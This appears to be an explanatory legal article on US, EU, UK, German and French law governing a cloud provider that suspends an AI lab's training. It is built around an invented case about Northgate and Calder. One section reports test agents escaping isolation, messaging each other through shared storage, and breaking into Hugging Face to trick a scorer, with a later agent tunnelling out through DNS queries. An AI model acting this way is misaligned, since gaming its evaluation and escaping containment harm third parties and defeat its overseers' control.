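# Competition law and cloud-switching rules when a cloud provider cuts off an AI developer

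## How a cloud provider can cut off an AI developer, and which laws apply

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, do much of that training on computers they rent from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and the specialist CoreWeave. A provider that suspends, terminates or does not renew a lab's service (a cutoff) can halt a model's development. It might do so because it thinks the model is dangerous. But some of the largest providers also build their own models, and a lab cut off by one of them can argue that the danger is an excuse to get rid of a rival. Competition law, which limits what powerful firms may do to their rivals and customers, governs part of that dispute. In the European Union, the newer Data Act adds rules on how customers switch cloud providers.

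### What a lab rents, and what a cutoff does to a training run

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Building a data centre for this takes a lot of capital, and renting one can be much quicker. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site in Tennessee. The deal was to bring more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts online within the month, according to Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

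*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) describes how Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent chips to AI developers, resell their models, invest in them and compete with them, all at once. It judges the effect on competition to have been positive on balance so far, with limited evidence that the big clouds have unduly constrained developers' choices. These conclusions call for some caution because Amazon and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project behind the paper. However, the paper also reports that the three companies appear to win an even larger share of AI developers' business than of ordinary cloud business.

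The harm from a cutoff depends on its form. A training run saves its state at intervals in a file called a checkpoint, from which it can restart. If the provider suspends the service, the lab loses the work done since the last checkpoint, usually a small part of the total, and the time the chips stand idle. If the suspension also covers storage, the lab cannot retrieve the checkpoint to resume training elsewhere. After a termination, the lab has to find another cluster of similar size, which may not be available, then move its data and adapt its software to different machines. Non-renewal is the least harmful because the lab knows the date in advance. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that the Colossus lease has a base period of 180 days, followed by a right to cancel on 90 days' notice. Three months' notice gives a lab time to plan,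 which it doesn't have if it learns of a suspension only when its machines stop.

### What the contracts allow

The June 1, 2026 version of AWS's *Customer Agreement* lets AWS suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". This easily covers AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) that have broken into another company's servers. It is a much weaker fit for a fear that the finished model might one day help somebody build a weapon, though AWS could also cite a neighbouring clause on use that might expose it or others to liability.

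AWS may end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, so it needs neither clause if it can wait. After an ordinary termination, the customer has 30 days to retrieve its content. It does not have that right if AWS terminates for cause, which AWS may do immediately if the problem that led to a suspension cannot be fixed, or after 30 days if the customer has not fixed it. A lab that AWS removes as a security risk may therefore lose its contractual right to retrieve its checkpoints as well as its access to the chips.

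Other standard terms rely on a list of forbidden uses. A breach of Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* may lead to suspension, termination or both. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* let the company suspend reserved chips immediately on a material violation. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* lets the company decide which uses the policy covers, even if the policy doesn't describe them.

Large labs, however, do not have to accept standard terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, almost reverses the usual position. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI only in the listed cases: a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires it, a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave, an agreed outage, an event beyond CoreWeave's control, or unpaid bills. Danger to third parties is not on the list. Even if OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully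 or in breach of the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave expressly has no right to terminate the contract. Its sole remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers certain claims that others bring against CoreWeave.

One possible exception is OpenAI's duty to keep reasonable security controls against unauthorised use of the service, because CoreWeave could argue that escaping agents prove a material breach of it. But a material breach only starts a notice period in which OpenAI can fix the problem (the public copy of the contract omits its length), and after any termination CoreWeave must normally keep the service running through a transition period. These terms don't allow CoreWeave to stop the service the same day on its own judgement. To do that, a provider bound by terms like these would first have to persuade a court or regulator to act.

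### Real cutoffs and the Hugging Face break-in

No cloud provider is publicly known to have stopped a frontier lab's training on safety grounds, but providers have suspended customers that were not AI labs. AWS dropped the social network Parler in 2021, and *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026) reports a major outage at the hosting company Railway, which blamed Google for suspending its account by mistake. AI companies have also cut each other off, as Anthropic did with the coding tool Windsurf, but Windsurf lost access to finished models rather than to the chips needed to train one.

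When frontier training has stopped for safety reasons, the labs have stopped it themselves. OpenAI did so for two weeks from late July 2026, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* when the pause became public in August. Anthropic also paused part of its training, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. In June, by contrast, an abrupt government export ban made Anthropic switch models off, as Wheatley (2026) described in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*.

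The nearest thing to a private safety cutoff is a threat. After the Colossus deal Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also trains the Grok models, wrote that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) pointed out that the press release contained no such clause, and Euronews (2026) had no confirmation that the contract did. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would personally decide what counts as harm. The Next Web saw a different use for the short lease: SpaceX can take the chips back if Grok needs them. A safety reason and a commercial reason would then produce exactly the same act, and an outsider would struggle to say which had moved the company. (Even this cutoff would not have interrupted training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus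 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic uses the site for inference, the running of finished models for users.)

An incident in July 2026 shows the kind of evidence that might prompt a provider to cut off a developer. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reconstructed how. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they could all install software from a shared server, and they left messages for each other in its storage. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given hacking exercises that were impossible to solve and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked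 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information. The counts are approximate because there was so much data that METR had to use unreliable AI tools for much of the analysis.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, another cloud firm. A provider may therefore find its own customers among the victims. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27, and OpenAI's staff decided the evaluation could continue, which weakens the argument that a provider can safely leave the decision to the lab. The first repairs also did not hold. On September 20, a month after OpenAI announced new controls, an agent used the system that translates web addresses to send queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training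 again, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

The incident is an awkward model for a provider that halts a training run, because the July agents escaped from an evaluation. Such a provider would have to explain why it stopped the training and not the evaluation, though this is easier to explain because OpenAI itself paused training on both occasions.

### An invented case: Northgate and Calder

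Suppose that Northgate, a cloud company, also trains frontier models. Competition lawyers would call it a vertically integrated provider, meaning a supplier that competes with its own customers. One customer is Calder, a frontier lab, which rents a large cluster on a fixed-term contract with two years left and a suspension clause like AWS's. Calder sells its models in the United States and the EU, and a European company in its group signed the contract, so both US and EU law apply to the dispute.

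Calder is eight weeks into a twelve-week training run when Northgate's security staff find that agents Calder was testing have left their test environment and entered another company's servers. Northgate suspends the run that afternoon, citing safety. Calder replies that the real reason is that its next model was about to overtake Northgate's. Northgate has no comparable run under way.

Each of four variations changes one fact:

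- **(a)** Northgate builds no models. It has no rival to remove, and Calder must find some other motive.
- **(b)** Northgate does have a comparable run under way, and continues it. Calder will ask why the danger applies only to Calder.
- **(c)** Northgate and two other large providers agree that none of them will serve Calder. The safety effect is greater, since Calder cannot simply move the run, and so is the harm to Calder.
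- **(d)** Calder had already given notice that it was switching to another provider. The suspension now looks as if it might be a punishment for leaving, and it lands on a customer that is trying to get its data out.

### The statutes, their enforcers and the penalties

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US antitrust (competition) statute. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Breaking it requires at least two parties, so it applies mainly to variation (c). Calder would rely on Section 2 in the basic case, because it prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to, which a firm can do alone. The Department of Justice can seek an injunction or prosecute. The maximum criminal penalty is a $100 million fine for a company, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. Fines can be higher if the gain or loss was larger. Prosecutors mostly reserve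 criminal charges for cartels that fix prices or rig bids. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, and state attorneys general can also sue.

Calder is probably the bigger threat to Northgate. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets a firm whose business is harmed by an antitrust violation recover three times its loss plus its legal costs, and ask a court to order that service be restored. If the delay cost Calder $500 million in profit, a complete victory would bring it $1.5 billion in damages.

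EU law makes a similar distinction in Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 101 covers agreements and looser coordination between firms. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which is roughly the power to act without much regard to rivals and customers. The European Commission and the national competition authorities enforce both. The Commission can order a firm to end an infringement and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. This limit is based on the whole group's turnover, not just its cloud business, so a group with sales of €200 billion could be fined up to €20 billion, although most fines are far below the limit. A firm that ignores an order risks further payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Calder could complain to the Commission, which may give the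 case low priority, or sue in a national court. The court could award its full loss, including lost profit and interest, but not triple damages. Separately, the Digital Markets Act imposes fixed duties on companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, with no need to prove dominance. It allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

The Data Act's switching rules have applied since September 2025. They give customers of a "data processing service", the Act's term for a cloud service, the right to move to another provider with their data, and they limit what the old provider may charge for the move. Calder would not have to show that Northgate is dominant or meant any harm. GPU cloud providers treat the rules as covering them. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum*, for example, sets out how the company complies and has a part on termination under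 Article 25, which governs contract terms for switching. Each member state names its own enforcement authority and sets its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, so there is no single EU-wide maximum for breaches of these rules. A customer can complain to the authority or go to court. This law matters most in variation (d).

Northgate would no doubt first rely on its contract with Calder, which allowed it to suspend service. That may be a complete answer to a claim for breach of contract, but it does not answer a competition claim, because two parties cannot agree to set aside a law that protects the market as a whole. *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers’ Relationships*, a note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, warns that developers bring antitrust claims against software platforms even though the platforms' agreements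 usually let them end access without cause. Developers do so especially when the platform offers a competing product, and courts have sometimes granted temporary orders blocking the cutoff. But the note, from a firm that has acted for both sides in such disputes, accepts that the normal American rule is "no duty to deal".

A cutoff can also break a contract without breaking competition law. If Calder had negotiated terms like those in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, it could sue over the suspension without proving market power or motive. That contract's caps on damages do not protect a party guilty of willful misconduct, and Calder would argue that a deliberate suspension in breach of the contract was willful misconduct.

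## How much market power a supplier needs before these duties apply

If Northgate has only a modest share of its market, it could cut off Calder purely to hurt a rival without breaking Section 2 of the Sherman Act or Article 102. Both laws leave such a firm almost free to choose its customers. Calder would therefore have to prove Northgate's market power before a court looked seriously at why the service stopped. Judging by the public evidence about real cloud providers, many such claims would fail at this step.

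### Monopoly power and dominance

The US Supreme Court defined monopoly power in 1956, in a case about cellophane, as the power to control prices or exclude competition. Direct proof is rare, so courts usually infer it from a high market share that new competitors cannot easily erode. No statute sets the figure. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough, that 60 or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. Courts have stayed close to that scale. A claim of monopoly power is fairly safe above 70%, uncertain between 50% and 70%, and usually fails below 50%. In 2024 a judge found Google a monopolist in general search with a share of about 90%. Apple's 52 to 57% of mobile game transactions was not enough in Epic Games's case against it.

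A smaller share may be enough for attempted monopolisation. Calder would have to show that Northgate engaged in exclusionary conduct with a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. One federal appeals court suggested in 1992 that judges should presumptively reject such claims when the share is below 30%, usually reject them between 30% and 50%, and take them seriously above 50%.

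Calder's complaint involves two markets, because Northgate sells computing power and also competes with Calder in AI models. If Calder claims that Northgate used its strength in cloud computing to gain an advantage in models, US law also requires a dangerous probability that Northgate will monopolize the market for models, as the Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). As long as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, removing Calder would probably not bring Northgate close to a monopoly in models.

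EU law has a lower threshold. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice described dominance as economic strength that lets a firm behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. United Brands had 40 to 45% of its market. Since *AKZO* (1991), the Court has presumed that a firm with a stable share of 50% is dominant unless the firm shows exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's 2009 guidance called dominance unlikely below 40%, though the EU courts upheld a finding of dominance against British Airways after its share had fallen to just under 40%. EU law also lets Calder rely on Northgate's dominance in the market for computing power and harm in the market for models, without showing that Northgate is about to take over the market for models.

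A provider with a 45% market share could therefore be dominant under EU law but fall well short of monopoly power under US law. Neither status is illegal in itself, but either one makes the provider's conduct subject to these laws.

### Shares of the whole cloud market

Each of these percentages is a share of some market, and the parties in a cloud case would disagree most about which market to use. Competition authorities usually start by asking whether a hypothetical company that sold all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise prices by 5 to 10%. If it couldn't because too many customers would switch to something else, the market is too narrow and the authority adds the substitutes.

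Northgate would prefer the market to be defined as all cloud services, where it competes with hundreds of firms for every kind of customer. The most thorough recent official figures for such a market come from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which published the final decision of its cloud investigation on July 31, 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each received 30 to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, the rented computing, storage and networking on which other services run, with Google a distant third. The CMA concluded that AWS and Microsoft each had significant market power, partly because fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. It did not need to decide whether either was dominant, because the test in a UK market investigation is only whether some feature of the market harms competition.

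The French competition authority reported in 2023 that Amazon took 46% of French revenue from cloud infrastructure and platform services in 2021, and Microsoft 17%. If a court treated France as a separate market and the figure still held, Amazon might be dominant there. However, Amazon sells much the same service across Europe, which supports defining a wider market, where its share may be lower. Synergy Research Group, a consultancy, put worldwide shares at 29% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google in the third quarter of 2025.

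On these figures, no provider has monopoly power over cloud services under US law. In Europe, AWS and Microsoft are close to the threshold for dominance, and a court could rule that either is dominant if switching is as rare as the CMA found. A third-placed provider is well below that threshold.

### Shares of computing power for AI training

Calder would answer that it cannot train a frontier model on the servers that run a shop's website. In the thought experiment, a company that controlled every large cluster of AI chips could surely charge labs 10% more without driving them to ordinary servers. That is a good argument for treating AI training compute as a separate market, but it helps Calder only if Northgate has a higher share of this smaller market, and no competition authority has published shares for it.

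The big labs' purchases suggest that no supplier is dominant. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft alone, has since signed with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and in November 2025 it announced a $38 billion contract with AWS. Anthropic trains on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips, and has agreed to buy capacity from Microsoft. A lab that can choose among five suppliers can negotiate its next contract from a strong position. Specialists such as CoreWeave have also grown very quickly, so it is hard to argue that new suppliers cannot enter the market.

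Three things weaken this evidence. First, a lab that uses five clouds may still depend on one of them for a particular run, because the chips in a run must exchange data constantly and software written for one kind of chip needs work before it performs well on another. Second, the labs' suppliers are often also their investors. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could raise the developers' switching costs and affect access to computing power. Third, when customers have booked most large clusters years ahead, a provider with 15% of the market might own the only large cluster free this month.

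The shortage would be a problem for Calder, but it is weak proof of dominance. Courts look for lasting market power, and a shortage that the next few data centres will relieve may not count. The shortage would help Calder more under the EU indispensability test, which is whether a rival has any realistic substitute for the input it lost. Calder would still have to prove dominance.

Calder might argue that the largest providers are dominant together. Meyers and Bourreau's observation about the combined share of AI developers' business that Microsoft, Amazon and Google win would support that argument, but it wouldn't help prove that any one of them is dominant. EU law recognises collective dominance, where several firms adopt a common policy on the market, with or without an agreement. It normally requires that each firm can observe what the others do and punish any that departs from the policy.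 Cloud companies negotiate AI contracts in private and compete hard for them, so the argument is unlikely to succeed. US courts have mostly rejected shared monopoly claims.

### A customer already locked in

The narrowest market Calder could propose is Northgate's service to customers that have already built their systems around it. Northgate would be the only seller in that market, so its share would be 100%, whatever its size elsewhere.

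The main authority for this argument is *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1992. Kodak sold photocopiers and microfilm equipment, and independent companies repaired them, often more cheaply than Kodak did. In the mid-1980s Kodak began selling spare parts only to owners who used its repair service or repaired their machines themselves, and the independents sued. Kodak replied that it had no market power over the machines, since buyers could choose another make. It argued that if it overcharged for repairs, people would stop buying its copiers.

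By six votes to three, the Court refused to treat this argument as a rule that decided the case before trial. It said competition for new machines might not protect existing owners, for two reasons. Buyers may be unable to work out what parts and repairs will cost over a machine's life when they buy it, and replacing the machine later is expensive. A seller with enough locked-in customers could then gain more by overcharging them than it loses in new sales. Kodak controlled nearly all the parts for its machines and 80 to 95% of the service. A jury later found against Kodak, and in 1997 an appeals court upheld most of the finding of liability.

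Lock-in has a limit that a little arithmetic makes clear. If leaving Northgate would cost Calder $200 million, Northgate can extract up to about $200 million more than its rivals would charge before Calder does better by leaving. This is power over Calder, but most customers of most suppliers have some cost of leaving, and courts did not want every contract dispute to become a monopoly case. Many of them therefore limited *Kodak* to sellers that changed their policy after customers had committed themselves. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the appeals court for California and neighbouring states set out four conditions:

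- customers did not generally know of the restriction when they made the original purchase;
- significant information costs stopped them from estimating the cost over the product's lifetime;
- switching would cost them a significant amount, in money or otherwise;
- the ordinary tests of substitution do not undermine the one-brand market.

Calder can probably meet the third condition, since it may still owe Northgate two years of payments on top of the cost of moving the run. The first is much harder to meet because the suspension clause was in the contract Calder signed. The second is also difficult because a frontier lab has lawyers and engineers who can price the risk of losing a supplier, and it can bargain over the clause, as OpenAI did with CoreWeave.

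*Kodak* is also an awkward precedent because Kodak's policy drove its competitors, independent repair firms, out of the market for repairing Kodak machines, where Kodak wanted the business for itself. Northgate has no competitor in the "market" for its own cloud service to Calder, and it gains no sales there by refusing to sell. Calder fears the loss of a competitor in AI models, but the lock-in theory doesn't show that Northgate has monopoly power in that market. Calder would have a better case if, for example, Northgate had sold it a long contract with narrow suspension terms and then widened them halfway through, though the harm to competition would still fall outside the market for Northgate's cloud service.

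Under EU law, a supplier with a small share of product sales can also be dominant in the spare parts for its own products. In *Hugin* (1979), a Swedish maker of cash registers with about 12% of sales in the common market stopped supplying spare parts to a British firm that serviced its machines. The Court of Justice accepted that Hugin was dominant in parts for Hugin registers, but annulled the Commission's decision because the conduct did not affect trade between member states. Since then the Commission has asked whether buyers could compare lifetime costs, whether they were likely to do so, and whether enough of them would switch to another brand in reasonable time if the seller exploited its existing customers. Frontier labs buy in huge quantities and negotiate with several clouds, so they are close to the ideal informed buyer, who does not need this protection.

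### The Digital Markets Act and the AWS and Azure proceedings

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission can designate a gatekeeper without defining a market, which avoids most of this argument. A company is presumed to qualify if it meets two tests. It must have had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or have a market value of at least €75 billion. The service in question must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

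The DMA covers cloud computing, but its user thresholds fit cloud services badly because a shopping app that runs on AWS may have millions of shoppers who never knowingly use AWS. The DMA therefore lets the Commission designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced two such investigations on November 18, 2025, one into AWS and one into Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

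On June 25, 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated even though they miss the thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes them as the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, without giving market shares. The Commission relies on their entrenched customers, high switching costs and long-standing lead, and on turnover and investment that seem to have far outpaced their competitors'. It also reasons that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud, and that much of the extra demand AI creates appears to stay with them.

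InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that AWS argued the rules would reduce investment and innovation in Europe. It also reports Microsoft's complaint that the investigation had left out Google's cloud business and its Gemini models. That omission leaves a gap for a lab in Calder's position, because Google both trains frontier models and rents out computing power, and these proceedings would not change its duties as a cloud provider.

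The Commission's final decision on AWS and Azure was due in November. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported on October 2 that it was in draft. The Commission had still not made the decision on November 30, when Dobler (2026), in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen*, described the extra duties as something it wanted to impose. On December 6, Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote that two unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect the designation but that the Commission had not yet made it. Neither cloud service was therefore a gatekeeper service at that date, although Amazon and Microsoft already are gatekeepers for other services. If the Commission designates the cloud services, the two companies will have six months to comply.

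### What a cloud gatekeeper would have to do

Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, summarised the consequences for Reuters as limits on self-preferencing and requirements for interoperability and data portability. The DMA is narrower than this suggests, because its drafters wrote many of the duties with app stores, search engines and phones in mind. The ban on self-preferencing in Article 6(5) concerns how a gatekeeper ranks products, and the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants, so neither obviously applies to a rented cluster of chips.

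Other duties fit a lab better. Article 6(2) prohibits a gatekeeper from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them, so a cloud company could not study a lab's training runs to improve its own. Articles 6(9) and 6(10) give users free access to the data they provide or generate on the service. Calder might use these to ask for its checkpoints, but it would first have to show that it counts as a business user, which the DMA defines as someone who uses the service in the course of providing goods or services to end users. This is easy to show for a lab that serves a finished model from the cloud and more debatable for one still training its model.

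Article 6(12) is the closest thing in the DMA to a general duty to deal. It requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access for business users. It applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to cloud services.

That leaves Article 6(13). Its first sentence forbids a gatekeeper to have "general conditions for terminating the provision of a core platform service that are disproportionate", and the second requires that users be able to exercise the conditions of termination without undue difficulty. Read alone, the first sentence could cover the gatekeeper's own right to terminate. Calder would argue that a clause is disproportionate if it lets Northgate drop a customer immediately, on its own judgement and without giving the customer access to stored data.

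The DMA's preamble makes this reading hard to defend. It explains the rule in terms of customers who want to leave. Unsubscribing should be no more complicated than subscribing, and the gatekeeper should not charge extra for it. The rule also concerns general conditions (the standard terms), not a decision to end one customer's service. If Calder persuaded a court that the clause was disproportionate, Northgate would have to rewrite it, for example by adding a notice period or a chance to retrieve data, but would not have to keep Calder as a customer. No other duty in the DMA requires a cloud gatekeeper to keep a customer either.

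The DMA could still matter in variation (d), where Calder has given notice to leave. Article 13(6) prohibits a gatekeeper from degrading its service to users who exercise their rights under the Act. Calder could argue that a customer who terminates under Article 6(13) is exercising such a right, and that stopping its machines during the notice period severely degrades the service. Northgate would answer that it acted because of the escaped agents and would have done so even if Calder had not given notice.

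The Commission has doubts about how well these rules suit cloud services. Its third investigation, opened on the same day as the other two, examines whether the existing duties deal effectively with unfair practices in the sector. The Commission can update some DMA duties after such an investigation, which could perhaps lead to a rule on how a cloud gatekeeper suspends customers, though none exists today.

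### Strategic market status in the UK

The UK's equivalent is strategic market status, which the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 created. The CMA may designate a firm that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity linked to the UK, and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The firm must also have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The Act sets no minimum market share. The CMA looks at least five years ahead when judging whether market power is entrenched.

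The CMA writes conduct requirements for each designated firm, whereas designation under the DMA automatically triggers a list of duties. The Act allows the CMA to require fair and reasonable terms, to prohibit a firm from favouring its own products, and to require an explanation and reasonable notice before changes that would materially affect users. The CMA could use these powers to write a rule about cutoffs that the DMA lacks, for instance that a designated cloud provider must give reasons and keep stored data available. Requiring a provider to keep supplying a particular lab would be a much bigger step.

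The inquiry group behind the 2025 cloud decision recommended that the CMA prioritize investigating AWS and Microsoft for this status, beginning in early 2026. The recommendation did not bind the CMA and imposed no duties on either company. A provider owes duties under this regime only after the CMA has designated it for a relevant activity and then imposed a requirement on it.

### German and French rules on dependence and sudden termination

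EU competition law allows member states to apply stricter rules than Article 102 to a single firm's conduct. Germany and France both do, and their rules may pose a greater risk to Northgate than the better-known ones.

Section 20 of the German Competition Act (GWB) applies to a firm with "relative" market power. Calder would have to show that it depends on Northgate, meaning that it has no sufficient and reasonable way to switch to other providers and that its bargaining power is clearly too weak to balance Northgate's. It would not have to show that Northgate is strong in the market as a whole. If Calder is dependent in this sense, Northgate may not unfairly impede it or treat it differently from similar customers without an objective reason. Until 2021 the rule protected only small and medium-sized firms, but it now protects firms of any size.

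German courts have recognised several kinds of dependence, and two of them fit an AI lab well. One arises when a firm has built its business around a particular partner. In 2015, for example, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a company specialising in tuning Porsches could depend on Porsche for parts. The other arises when a customer loses its usual supplier and a shortage prevents it from finding another. A lab could plead both if it has written its software for one provider's chips and other large clusters are full. Northgate would reply that Calder is a sophisticated company that chose to put so much of its work in one place. A court may accept that Calder is dependent but protect it only for the time it needs to find an alternative. The cut-off must also affect competition in Germany, and sales of Calder's models there would probably be enough to show this.

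Germany has a separate rule for the largest technology groups. Under Section 19a, the Federal Cartel Office can designate a company as having paramount significance across markets and then prohibit specific practices, including favouring its own products and impeding competitors. It has designated Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, the three biggest cloud companies. But a prohibition applies only once the office issues an order, which would come too late for the run that Northgate had stopped.

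The French rule applies even if the supplier has no market power. Article L. 442-1, II of the Commercial Code makes a business liable if it abruptly ends an established commercial relationship, even in part, without adequate written notice. The relationship must have been regular and stable enough for the other side to expect it to continue. The court decides how much notice was due based mainly on the length of the relationship, but also considers trade custom and how hard it would be for the customer to find another supplier. A firm that gives 18 months' notice cannot be held liable for giving too little. Because the rule covers partial terminations, a long suspension might also count.

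The customer can usually recover the profit margin it lost during the notice period it should have been given. Suppose Calder had rented from Northgate for four years and a French court thought six months' notice was right. If Northgate gave none, and Calder lost €20 million of margin a month, the award would be around €120 million. Calder would find the monthly figure difficult to prove, because a half-trained model doesn't yet earn any revenue.

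Northgate has one strong defence, because the rule allows termination without notice if the other party has failed to perform its obligations. Courts require the failure to be serious. If agents used Northgate's machines to break into another company's servers, that would be good evidence of a serious failure. A general fear about what the finished model might do would not be, unless the contract prohibited the training itself. Northgate may also avoid the rule if another country's law governs the contract, because French courts have been inconsistent on whether the rule overrides that choice of law.

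### Where Northgate stands

Suppose now that Northgate has 35% of cloud spending in the United States and in the EU, and 25% of the rented computing power for frontier training. Calder rents most of its chips from Northgate and has one smaller contract elsewhere. In the table, no authority has designated Northgate under any of the special regimes.

| Rule | Northgate's position | What would change it |
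|---|---|---|
| US monopolisation | Well below the threshold | A share near 70% in a market the court accepts |
| US attempted monopolisation | Very probably below it | More than half of the market for frontier models, and few strong rivals |
| EU dominance | Probably below it | A national market where its share is above 40%, with very little switching |
| Market limited to locked-in customers | Probably fails, since Calder knew of the suspension clause | Northgate widened the clause after Calder had committed itself |
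| Digital Markets Act | Not covered | Designation, which would still not oblige it to keep Calder |
| UK strategic market status | Not covered | Designation and a conduct requirement on suspensions |
| German Section 20 | Possibly covered | A suitable cluster that Calder could rent elsewhere in time |
| French sudden termination | Covered if French law applies and the relationship is established | Proof that Calder seriously breached the contract |

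In variation (a), where Northgate builds no models, its share of computing power is unchanged, so these answers stay the same, except that the question of attempted monopolisation of models no longer arises. In variation (b), running its own comparable model doesn't give Northgate more power as a supplier. In variation (c), Calder could challenge the agreement between the three providers without proving that any of them is dominant. Variation (d) helps Northgate against the German claim, because a lab that has already arranged to move to another provider will find it hard to argue that it had nowhere else to go.

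## United States law: when refusing to deal is unlawful

Even if Calder could prove that Northgate had a monopoly on computing power for AI training, US law would let Northgate refuse to supply it in most circumstances. The exceptions come from a few Supreme Court decisions about electricity, newspapers and skiing, and courts have read them narrowly since 2004.

### The freedom to choose customers

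In 1919 the Supreme Court heard a criminal case against Colgate, a soap maker that refused to supply shops that undercut its set prices. The Court sided with Colgate, saying that the Sherman Act does not restrict a private firm's right to decide with whom it will deal, "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". Prosecutors had not accused Colgate of such a purpose, so the Court did not have to decide whether a firm that had one could lawfully refuse to deal.

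Justice Antonin Scalia gave three reasons for this freedom in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) (*Trinko*). First, forcing a firm to share the network behind its success gives both the firm and its rivals less incentive to build networks. Second, judges would have to set the price, quantity and other terms of the deal, which they are poorly suited to do. Third, competitors forced to negotiate may collude. Scalia also quoted the 1919 rule but left out its opening words about monopoly.

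The worry about judges setting terms is weaker than usual in Calder's case. Northgate had already agreed to a price, a number of chips and a fixed term, so a judge could hold it to those terms for the remaining two years. After that, the usual worry applies, because somebody would have to decide what Calder should pay under a new contract.

### Otter Tail's power lines

Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, under franchises that lasted 10 to 20 years. When these ran out, some towns decided to distribute electricity themselves. They needed power from outside, but Otter Tail refused to sell it to them wholesale or carry other producers' power to them over its lines. In 1973 the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this violated Section 2, because Otter Tail had used its control of the lines to stop the towns from replacing it.

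In *Trinko*, Scalia pointed out that Otter Tail already carried power for other customers, so the towns were asking for a service it sold. Calder can likewise argue that Northgate already rents clusters to other customers. But the towns had no practical alternative to Otter Tail's lines, whereas several companies rent out large clusters.

### The Aspen lift ticket

Most claims like Calder's rely on *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). The Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. In every season but one since 1962, skiers had been able to buy a six-day ticket for all the mountains, and the owners usually shared the revenue according to how many skiers used each one. In 1978 Aspen Skiing offered Highlands a fixed 12.5% of the revenue, well below its historical average. One of Aspen Skiing's directors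 later told a Highlands official that he had advocated making "an offer that [it] could not accept". Highlands rejected the offer, and the joint ticket ended.

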